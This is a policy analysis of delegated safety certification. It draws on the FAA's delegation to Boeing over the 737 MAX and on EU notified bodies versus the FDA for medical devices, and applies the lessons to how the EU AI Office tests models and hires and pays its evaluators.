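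In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32 per cent) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 per cent).

These percentages weight routine and critical tasks equally, so they don't show how much risk the FAA had handed over. Under the programme, the agency was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep the new or safety-critical ones. Stein and colleagues count aviation among the fields where public bodies are heavily involved in every step, and the figures show how much such a general description can leave out.

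The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 employees in 2019, about one for every 33 Boeing representatives. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, and they had to oversee the findings delegated to Boeing as well as make the ones the FAA had kept. Two technical staff covered each Boeing programme, and some were new to the job. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation (DOT) counted 47 employees in the office in early 2021, according to World of Aviation.

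Warnings came before the crashes. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many people it needed to oversee delegated work. Its inspectors often reported minor problems such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, three unions representing agency staff wrote that checks after certification were unlikely to find unsafe designs.

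### What the FAA didn't know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

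Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres. During development, the company extended the system to low speeds and increased how far it could move the stabiliser, the control surface at the tail. The table draws on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to react to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew had told the agency |
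| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact"; a representative agreed | The committee found no evidence that the representative told the agency |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful version | Hours later, the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual; the officials responsible learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
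| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not pass them on |

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so the simulator result should have mattered a great deal. Yet Boeing had no duty to share it, and the committee accepts that some of these omissions broke no rules. Some representatives may also have been afraid to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

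The FAA at first kept the review of some MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But the agency would also have needed better documents. Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revised from those for the previous 737, and had not updated some of them after the redesign. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

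The review also questioned how the safety assessment calculated the probability of one kind of MCAS failure. This failure was classed as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. The assessment multiplied the probability that the system would fail by one in a thousand, the assumed probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range. The system could therefore pass with a failure probability of one in 10,000. According to the review, this approach was non-standard, and the one-in-a-thousand figure seemed to be meant for choosing flight tests. An agency specialist could have objected only after reading the full assessment.

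The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA significantly misunderstood MCAS and didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first accident. The FAA also lacked adequate guidance on adding new technology to an existing model. Following the process more closely would therefore not have solved the problem.

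### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS shortly after take-off from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised that the crew could cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. That crew landed safely but did not record what they had done.

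Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered that the manufacturer's instructions for dealing with such a runaway stabiliser be added to the flight manual, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after China, the EU and Canada had done so. In a later review, the inspector general found that the agency's steps after the accidents were in line with its overall risk assessment process, according to HSToday.

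### The 2020 law and what followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- The FAA must approve each person a company selects to act on its behalf.
- For large airliners, the agency may not delegate findings until it has checked the underlying assumptions about how people will behave, including how quickly pilots react.
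- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- A company can face penalties for interfering with its representatives' work for the FAA.

These rules directly address the failures in the MCAS case, but they can't supply the specialists needed to check an assumption. Two months after the law passed, the DOT Office of Inspector General said it was still unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. The office acknowledged that the agency had addressed many earlier deficiencies, according to AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), but concluded that "much work remains", as quoted in Gates's *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (2021). The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

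In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made retaliation against representatives less likely but still possible. That year the FAA also extended its safety management system rules, which require a company to look for hazards continuously, to aircraft manufacturers.

The FAA had meanwhile taken back a different task, issuing airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. It stopped letting Boeing do this for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency also limited Boeing's production. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

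By the start of 2026, the FAA had only partly restored delegation to Boeing for finished aircraft, while delegation for designs had never stopped. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years, subject to the limits in the 2020 law.

### The European regulator checks for itself

Before the 737 MAX crashes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had relied heavily on the FAA's findings for American aircraft, so if the FAA didn't know something about an aircraft, EASA might not know it either. In April 2019, EASA set conditions for letting the MAX fly again in Europe. EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating this to the FAA, and carry out its own broader review. The accidents also had to be sufficiently understood and crews adequately trained.

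EASA's engineers examined other critical flight-control functions as well as MCAS, and its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021. Both accepted the redesigned MCAS, which compares the two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. But EASA also let crews silence a distracting false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and temporarily banned certain high-precision landings. It also urged Boeing to develop a further source of data on the aircraft's angle, and Boeing agreed.

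The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the independent team of safety and flight-test experts that the agency set up to evaluate the redesign. But the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the recertification. A second regulator that runs its own tests helps protect against this kind of interference, even if it reaches the same conclusion as the first.

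### The defence of delegation

Supporters of delegation can point to the safety record. US airlines had one passenger fatality from 2010 to 2018, while operating roughly 10.5 to 11 million flights a year. Over about two decades, deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95 per cent. The FAA delegated work to manufacturers throughout, and most other aviation authorities delegate as well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the authority stays adequately involved.

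The record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but it doesn't establish that delegation is the reason. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also affect the figures, and many aircraft in service during those years were certified before the company-wide system existed. The American count also excludes the 346 deaths, because both crashes involved foreign airlines. Two months after the second crash, Dan Elwell, then head of the FAA, was still citing the figure of one fatality in ten years.

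The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure takes a harsher view and blames regulatory capture, an authority's drift towards serving the firms it checks. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international experts and the inspector general also found, as the committee did, that the FAA had understood too little about MCAS.

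The case against delegation itself is therefore weaker than the case against delegation without enough supervision. If the FAA did everything itself, it would need far more engineers and would still depend on Boeing for information about the design. The FAA could keep the benefits of delegation if it had enough specialists to recognise which findings it should not delegate and to take a task back when the design changed.

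### What this means for appointed experts

A regulator that can't judge the work it delegates has also delegated the decision. This applies to the outside experts whom the European Commission may appoint to test AI models. They must be independent of providers, so they have less reason than Boeing's representatives to protect the company they are assessing. But if they report that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and nobody at the AI Office can tell whether they tried hard enough to make it do so, the Office has to accept their conclusion.

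If the provider extends what the model can do during the evaluation, the results of tests the experts have already run may no longer hold, just as early assessments of MCAS did not cover the more powerful version. The Office should require the provider to report such changes, and should have someone on its own staff who can decide which tests to repeat. The experts should also be able to take their doubts directly to that person.

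The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess the 737 MAX because they had not been involved enough in the work. This gives the AI Office a reason to run some tests with its own staff, even when outside experts could finish them sooner.

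## Medical devices under European notified bodies and the American agency

Manufacturers can sell much the same heart valve or breast implant in Europe and the United States, but a different kind of organisation reviews it in each. In Europe, the manufacturer hires a notified body, a private or semi-public organisation that an EU country has designated to certify products. In the United States, the FDA's own staff review the riskiest devices. Few other industries allow such a direct comparison between reviewers chosen by the manufacturer and a central agency. However, the two systems have also required different amounts of evidence, so a difference in results may have little to do with who did the review.

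### Two routes for a high-risk implant

Under Regulation 2017/745, the EU's current device law, an implant in the highest risk class goes through six steps:

1. The manufacturer chooses a notified body that is competent for its type of device, signs a contract and pays the fees.
2. It compiles technical documentation on the design, the materials, the risks and the clinical evidence. For a new implant, it normally has to run a trial in patients.
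3. The notified body reviews the documentation and audits the quality management system, the procedures by which the company controls its designs, suppliers and production.
4. The notified body sends its assessment of the clinical evidence to a panel of independent experts, which may give an opinion. If the notified body doesn't follow the opinion, it must explain why.
5. The notified body issues a certificate for up to five years. The manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it throughout the EU.
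6. The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

National authorities designate and supervise the notified bodies and deal with dangerous products already on sale, but they don't approve individual implants.

In the United States, the manufacturer of a high-risk implant first asks the FDA for permission to test it in patients, and the agency has 30 days to respond. As with drugs, the company then runs the trial and agency staff judge the results, sometimes after consulting an outside panel. The agency usually inspects the factory too. The law allows 180 days for this review, known as premarket approval, but the agency can pause the count while the manufacturer answers questions.

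| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Notified body chosen by the manufacturer | FDA |
| Who pays for the review | Manufacturer pays the notified body | Manufacturer pays a fee to the FDA; taxpayers cover the rest |
| What the evidence must show | Safety, performance and clinical benefit | "Reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness |
| Can the manufacturer try another checker? | Yes, but it must disclose an earlier refusal | No |
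| Who inspects the factory | Notified body; authorities may also inspect | FDA |

Most moderate-risk devices take an easier route in the United States. Their manufacturers only have to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new trial.

### What the certifier checked at PIP

The worst failure of the European system involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). It obtained the CE mark for its silicone gel breast implants in 2000 through the German notified body TÜV Rheinland, according to the Department of Health's *Poly Implant Prostheses (PIP) Breast Implants*, the interim report of a British expert group. PIP then filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. The Independent's *Health regulator criticised* (2012) reports that this silicone was meant for mattresses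 and that around 47,000 British women are believed to have received the implants. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP became insolvent.

TÜV Rheinland had reviewed the design documents and audited PIP's quality management system. It announced each of its eight visits to the company between November 1998 and November 2008, so PIP had time to hide the industrial silicone. During those years TÜV Rheinland did not order tests of finished implants or inspect the company's business records. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017), Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland, argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using medical-grade silicone.

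The rules of the time did not clearly require more. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*, report that a German appeal court considered regular announced visits sufficient as long as nobody suspected improper production. The European Court of Justice (2017) later found that the directive then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced inspections or examine devices. They had to investigate further only once they had evidence that a device might not comply.

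It is less certain that a public agency would have caught PIP sooner. Lord Howe, the minister who led the British government's review, said that regulation alone could not prevent fraud. The French authorities were also responsible for policing the market throughout this period. *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2020), from the French medicines agency ANSM, traces their part in the affair, including their inspections, back to 1995.

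The FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000 because the company was selling saline-filled implants in the United States, and it sent PIP a warning letter about manufacturing problems. The FDA never approved PIP's silicone gel implants. The inspection shows that a visit by agency staff could reveal poor practice at a factory with a certified quality system, but not that the FDA would have discovered the industrial silicone.

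The medical harm was smaller than many patients had feared. Users and doctors linked the implants to ruptures and swelling, but the British expert group concluded that the silicone posed no long-term risk to health, according to a British government press release. This was luck rather than a result of certification, since TÜV Rheinland didn't know what the implants contained.

An auditor of AI models could make the same mistake by reading a provider's test reports and interviewing its staff without checking that customers are using the model described in the reports. The provider could then release a version with weaker safeguards undetected. Unannounced queries to the public version would be an inexpensive way to check.

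### Tighter rules and fewer certifiers

After the scandal, the EU considered how much of the checking to move to public authorities. Citeline's *EU Device Reform Proposal Adds More Government Scrutiny* describes an early plan to let a new coordination group scrutinise notified bodies' reports on selected devices before they went on sale. This proposal worried industry more than any other part of the plan, although it stopped well short of creating a European FDA. The final law, Regulation 2017/745, kept the notified bodies and added duties to make unannounced visits, test samples and demand better clinical evidence. The expert panels review the bodies' assessments of the riskiest implants.

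The regulation also made every notified body apply for a new designation, with experts from the Commission and other EU countries joining the national authority's assessment. Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices before the scandal, but only about 20 held the new designation when the regulation began to apply in May 2021. About 50 held it by 2025. Some of the fall was probably good, because weak certifiers left the market, but those that remained had more work on each device and many old certificates to replace.

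Long queues formed under the new regulation. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's figures. Certification commonly took 13 to 18 months, and hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe, so legislators postponed the deadlines.

| Deadline | Original date | Extended date |
|---|---|---|
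| New regulation begins to apply | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 |
| Old certificates end for the highest-risk devices and most implants | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2027 |
| Old certificates end for other devices | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2028 |

The pandemic caused the one-year delay. Legislators adopted the longer extensions in March 2023 because there were too few certifiers, and manufacturers could use them only if they had applied for a new certificate in time. As a result, some implants that passed under the old rules can stay on sale for more than ten years after the EU adopted the stricter ones.

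The Commission also proposed fully reassessing each notified body after five years instead of three, according to Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time*. This would give notified bodies more time for devices, but authorities would examine the bodies less often.

A legislature that wants compulsory audits of AI models could avoid part of this problem by accrediting auditors first and setting the starting date once enough have qualified. Otherwise it may have to choose between lowering its standards for auditors and postponing the audits.

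### Safety alerts for devices approved first in Europe

The best-known comparison of results is Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues' *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (2016). They identified 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched for American approvals, safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Of these, 206 reached both markets, and 63 per cent of those were on sale in Europe first, according to Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*.

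Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27 per cent) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14 per cent) approved first in the United States. After adjusting for other differences between the devices, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first group. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.4 to 6.2, so the data are consistent with a modest difference as well as a very large one.

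The cause of the difference is hard to identify because companies decided where to launch. Hwang and colleagues suggest that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm, as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016). If a company sells the first version of a heart valve in Europe, learns from the complaints and takes an improved valve to the United States, the first version would probably have more problems whoever had certified it. But the company could sell it so early only because European rules allowed this, so part of the difference is still due to the European system.

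The EU-first group also includes 103 devices that had not reached the American market by the end of the study. Their manufacturers may have dropped some after disappointing trials, or may never have applied for American approval. The number of alerts and recalls is also a poor measure of how many patients were hurt, because an authority that reacts to small faults will issue more alerts than one that ignores them.

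The study offers clearer evidence on openness. OrthoBuzz (2016), a blog for orthopaedic surgeons, notes that researchers had published trial results for fewer than half of the devices counted as major innovations, so doctors had to rely on the certificate for the rest. OrthoBuzz also notes that the FDA approved orthopaedic devices in this sample faster than Europe did, contrary to the common belief that Europe is always quicker.

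### What testing costs in lost access

A system with fewer recalls isn't necessarily better for patients, because they may have waited longer for useful devices. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to weigh the two effects for coronary stents, small tubes that keep heart arteries open. Suppose companies develop ten new stents, eight better than existing ones and two worse. Another year of trials would expose the two worse stents before doctors used them widely. But patients would wait a year longer for the eight better ones, and a company might abandon one of those because of the cost of the trials.

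Grennan and Town used survey data from hospital laboratories on the monthly price and quantity of each stent at each hospital. The United States required more testing than the EU, so they could compare how doctors' choices developed in the two markets. They found patterns consistent with doctors learning something valuable from the American trials. They then built a model of supply, demand and regulation to estimate how much testing would maximise total surplus, the value of the stents to their users and makers after costs.

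In this model, American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best possible one, while the EU would have gained from more testing before sale. A 2015 working-paper version estimated the possible European gain at 20 per cent of surplus. Better monitoring of products already on sale could have increased the surplus further.

These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that doctors' choices reveal how good a stent is. They also cover only stents. Doctors use stents in large numbers and for a narrow purpose, so evidence accumulates quickly. An implant that fails after 15 years would need a different balance.

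A researcher on the *BMJ* study of recalls said in TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* that European doctors seemed to wait for American trial results before recommending a new device. If so, European patients benefit from tests that European law doesn't require, and Europe's system would look worse without the FDA.

Above all, neither study isolates the effect of who does the checking, because both compare paid certifiers that asked for less evidence with a public agency that asked for more. The EU could order notified bodies to demand trials as large as the FDA's, and a public agency could accept small ones. Still, who does the checking can affect how much evidence is required. Where the law leaves open how much is enough, a manufacturer can look for a notified body that asks for less, whereas in the US it has no alternative to the FDA. Neither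 study measured how often manufacturers looked for a less demanding notified body.

### Private reviewers inside the American system

A 1997 US law also lets manufacturers of many lower-risk devices pay an accredited private reviewer to examine their application. The riskiest devices are not eligible. The reviewer sends a recommendation to the FDA, which then has 30 days to decide.

For years FDA staff repeated much of the private reviewers' work, so the programme saved the agency less effort than Congress had hoped. In an agreement with industry that took effect in 2017, the FDA promised to end routine re-reviews and to train and check the reviewers more carefully. Private review saves an authority effort only if the authority trusts the reviewers, and checking whether they deserve that trust takes some effort too.

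In 2007, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed a related scheme that let manufacturers hire accredited organisations to inspect their factories in place of the FDA. The organisations carried out only two such inspections between March 2004 and October 2006. Companies had to pay for an inspection and couldn't be sure of its consequences, while they could wait for the FDA to inspect them for free.

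Neither programme can show whether private or government reviewers are better, because manufacturers chose which products to send to private reviewers, those products carried lower risks, and the FDA kept the final decision. The inspection scheme does suggest that few companies will pay for an outside check they can avoid, which matters for voluntary audits such as those under California's SB 813.

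### The Commission's proposed revision

In December 2025 the Commission proposed another revision of the device rules, this time mainly to make them easier to follow. Notified bodies would still issue the certificates, but they would have to complete their assessments within set time limits, according to EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules*. The European Medicines Agency, which already supports the expert panels, would also help coordinate the system across the EU, offer companies scientific and regulatory expertise, and monitor shortages. Unlike the FDA, it would not approve devices itself.

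Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes proposed changes to the rules for devices already on sale. Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents and would have to update their safety reports less often. They could also agree a plan of future changes with the notified body and then make those changes without fresh approval.

Such plans could suit medical software that uses AI, since its makers may want to update it often. The looser reporting is harder to reconcile with Grennan and Town's finding that society would gain from better monitoring after sale. Reporting deadlines are only one part of monitoring, but later reports delay the regulator's response to faults.

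The changes can take effect only once Parliament and the Council adopt them. Separately, the Commission consulted until 23 January 2026 on more detailed rules for notified bodies, meant to make their procedures more consistent and their timelines clearer (summarised in Van Garsse, *Draft EU Implementing Act on Notified Body Procedure Published*). Tight time limits could cause approvals to bunch just before the deadline, as happened with drugs at the FDA.

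### Conformity assessment under the amended AI Act

The AI Act also uses notified bodies, for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. Before a high-risk system is sold, a conformity assessment checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider may often do this assessment alone, but some systems need a third party. Regulation 2026/1744, a July 2026 amendment to the Act, changed who is responsible for part of this work.

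Under the new Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for third-party assessments of a high-risk system if the system's provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. But the Commission "shall entrust" the tests to notified bodies, so its own staff do not carry them out.

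In November 2025 the European Commission originally proposed that it would "organise and carry out" the assessments itself and that it "may" delegate them to notified bodies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the negotiating texts from May 2026, shows that Parliament and the Council each changed "may" to "shall". The final wording still contains "in which case", left over from when delegation was optional.

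Suppose a provider builds an emotion-recognition system on its own general-purpose model and needs a third-party assessment. The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, but the provider pays it directly. If the notified body does poor work, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately. Article 75 doesn't specify how the Commission will select a notified body, but the provider evidently can't simply hire the one it prefers, as a device manufacturer can. This gives the notified body one less reason to be lenient, although the provider still pays it.

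The arrangement will cover few systems at first. Of the uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are currently subject to third-party assessment, and providers can often avoid it by following harmonised standards. The rule for systems built on a provider's own model also excludes AI in medical devices and other regulated products, which the notified bodies for those products will continue to assess. The high-risk rules apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027.

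The AI Office may also appoint outside experts and auditors to help monitor the systems it supervises (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For general-purpose models, however, it still relies on Article 92.

The shortage of certifiers could also return. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that EU countries have been late to designate assessment bodies under the AI Act. As a stopgap, notified bodies for products such as medical devices may assess AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to such products. Biometric systems have no stopgap. If only one or two notified bodies can assess them in December 2027, the Commission will find it hard to withdraw work from a careless one.

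## Hiring, paying and keeping government evaluators

The Commission can take work away from a careless tester only if somebody on its staff can recognise careless testing. People with this skill are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do.

### What an evaluation team needs

Suppose the AI Office wants to test whether a new model can break into a company's network. A specialist in cyberattacks designs tasks that a real attacker would have to complete. Machine-learning engineers connect the model to software tools, since a model without tools may look less capable than it is. A test for biological dangers needs a different specialist but much the same engineers.

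The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants from July, lists ten kinds of technology specialist. The main ones would divide an evaluation roughly as follows:

| Specialist | Part in an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning and software engineers | Connect the model to tools; write and run the test software |
| Safety specialists | Try to get round the safeguards; study the model's internal workings |
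| Risk specialists | Decide what would help someone build a weapon, attack a network or manipulate people |
| Security specialists | Protect the model's weights and the test results |
| Infrastructure specialists | Obtain and run the computing hardware |
| Social scientists | Design experiments and surveys on how a model affects people |
| Audit and compliance specialists | Compare the findings with the provider's legal duties |

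The Commission also wants lawyers, paralegals and operations staff to keep case files and track deadlines. But an authority that does its own examinations of complex products needs mostly technical people. According to Stein and colleagues, specialists make up more than 70 per cent of the FDA's auditing teams.

The team also needs secure computers, because any model weights the regulator receives are worth stealing, and a list of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker.

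The test questions need protection too. If they end up in a model's training data, the model may remember the answers, and its score is then a poor measure of its ability. The team therefore has to write questions that providers haven't seen, replace any that leak, and give the same questions to human experts for comparison. A score of 40 per cent on difficult virology questions would be alarming if practising virologists scored 25 per cent, though it may sound low on its own.

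### How many evaluators the AI Office has

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In August 2026 a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. If these figures count the same kinds of staff, the Office took about two years to reach the size announced for its launch.

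Most of the AI Office's staff don't evaluate models. That work belongs mainly to the AI safety unit, one of the office's six units. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 28 July 2026) put its size at 36. Four days later, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying Politico, put it at 37. Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández). Departures could explain the difference, or she may have counted people the press left out.

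The best estimate for August 2026 is that the unit had about 36 evaluators and support staff. AP reported on 31 July that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies, but adding them to the 36 to get a team of 74 is probably wrong. The Office had more than 140 staff before the summer and about 145 in August, so 38 people can't have joined in between unless almost as many left. AP may have mistaken the existing unit for a new one, or it may have meant future posts, since the Commission's July call was for about 40 people.

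Some of the 40 posts are meant for lawyers and paralegals rather than evaluators. The Commission intends to fill the posts during 2027 and divide them between the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance. It can postpone or cancel the recruitment if the EU's budget negotiations go badly.

The Office has also taken on more work. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. Hiring people to run the sandbox and supervise finished AI systems would not increase the number testing general-purpose models.

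The safety unit has between three and four people for each of the roughly ten providers of the most advanced models, and these staff also read safety reports and follow up incidents. Dagens PS puts the likely need at more than 150 people. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, for at least 160 by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone, which is more than the whole Office employs. These figures cover different groups of staff, including some who would supervise companies but not test models.

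### Pay, contracts and passports

Transformer found AI Office job advertisements offering salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. EU employees pay little tax, which narrows the gap. But a company employee who lost half of a $1 million package to tax would still keep $500,000, more than four times the Office's highest advertised salary.

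Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, points out that the Office pays well compared with most other employers in Europe. The Office can therefore probably find lawyers and administrators more easily than machine-learning engineers. It can't raise salaries on its own, because an EU regulation governs the terms of employment.

The contracts are also short. The 2027 recruits will start with one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. An engineer who joined in January 2027 would have to leave or find another kind of post by January 2033, when they might know the providers and their models best. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needed to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay.

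Applicants can also face a long wait. They had until 8 September 2026 to fill in a form and register in a separate EU database. When a post becomes vacant, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches and may invite them to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Someone who applied in September would wait almost four months for a post starting in January 2027, and about 15 months for one starting in December 2027. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. His institute campaigns for stricter AI rules and donates to Transformer's publisher, but the Commission's timetable makes the claim plausible.

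Senior posts took even longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from June 2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission had chosen Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. According to tportal, he has a doctorate in neuroscience but had not worked directly on AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant a year later. In July 2026, The Brussels Times reported that Alessandro Abate had been appointed (*EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

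Every recruit must be an EU citizen and know two official EU languages, one of them thoroughly. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, says the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small. Many move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer cities with a larger AI industry than Brussels. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, suspects that an unwritten preference for balancing the 27 nationalities narrows the choice further.

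The Office has still attracted some well-qualified people, among them Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but it has lost others. At least two employees moved to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. Outsiders can't calculate how many people leave each year because the Commission doesn't name most of its junior officials. Even a few departures matter in a unit of 36, where perhaps only one or two people know a particular danger well.

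### What the UK institute did differently

AISI, founded in 2023, grew faster than the AI Office, although it has no law to enforce.

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 145 (August 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | Most of the safety unit, plus some in other units | About 90 |
| Funding, as compared by the Center for Future Generations | €46.5 million | £100 million to begin with |
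| Pay | EU scales | Above typical civil service pay |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities for many technical posts |

The two sums may cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to yearly spending. But they suggest that AISI could offer its first recruits more computing power and more colleagues as well as better pay.

The British government also freed AISI from many of its usual procedures. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that this let it work like "great startups within government". AISI hired senior people with industry experience, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Such appointments can attract other researchers, who often choose a job for the people they will work with.

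Another difference, Uuk suggests, is that many AISI employees may work only on advanced models and take no part in regulation. A researcher who wants to run experiments may prefer that to preparing a case against a company. The AI Office can't drop its legal work, but it could give more of it to lawyers and operations staff so that engineers spend most of their time testing.

It is impossible to tell from one example how much each of these differences contributed. The citizenship rule and the pay scales would be harder to change in Brussels, where they apply to the Commission's contract staff in general. Faster hiring looks more achievable, for example if the Commission tested and interviewed specialists before a post became vacant.

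### Buying expertise through a tender

The AI Office can also buy the skills it can't hire. In 2025 the Commission prepared a tender worth €9.08 million for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes its six lots:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
2. Cyberattacks
3. Loss of control over a model
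4. Harmful manipulation
5. Sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI
6. Software and infrastructure for testing models on many benchmarks, including models that act on their own

For each of the first five, the contractors hold workshops on how harm could occur, develop evaluation tools, write a standard procedure and reporting template, and keep the Office informed of new risks.

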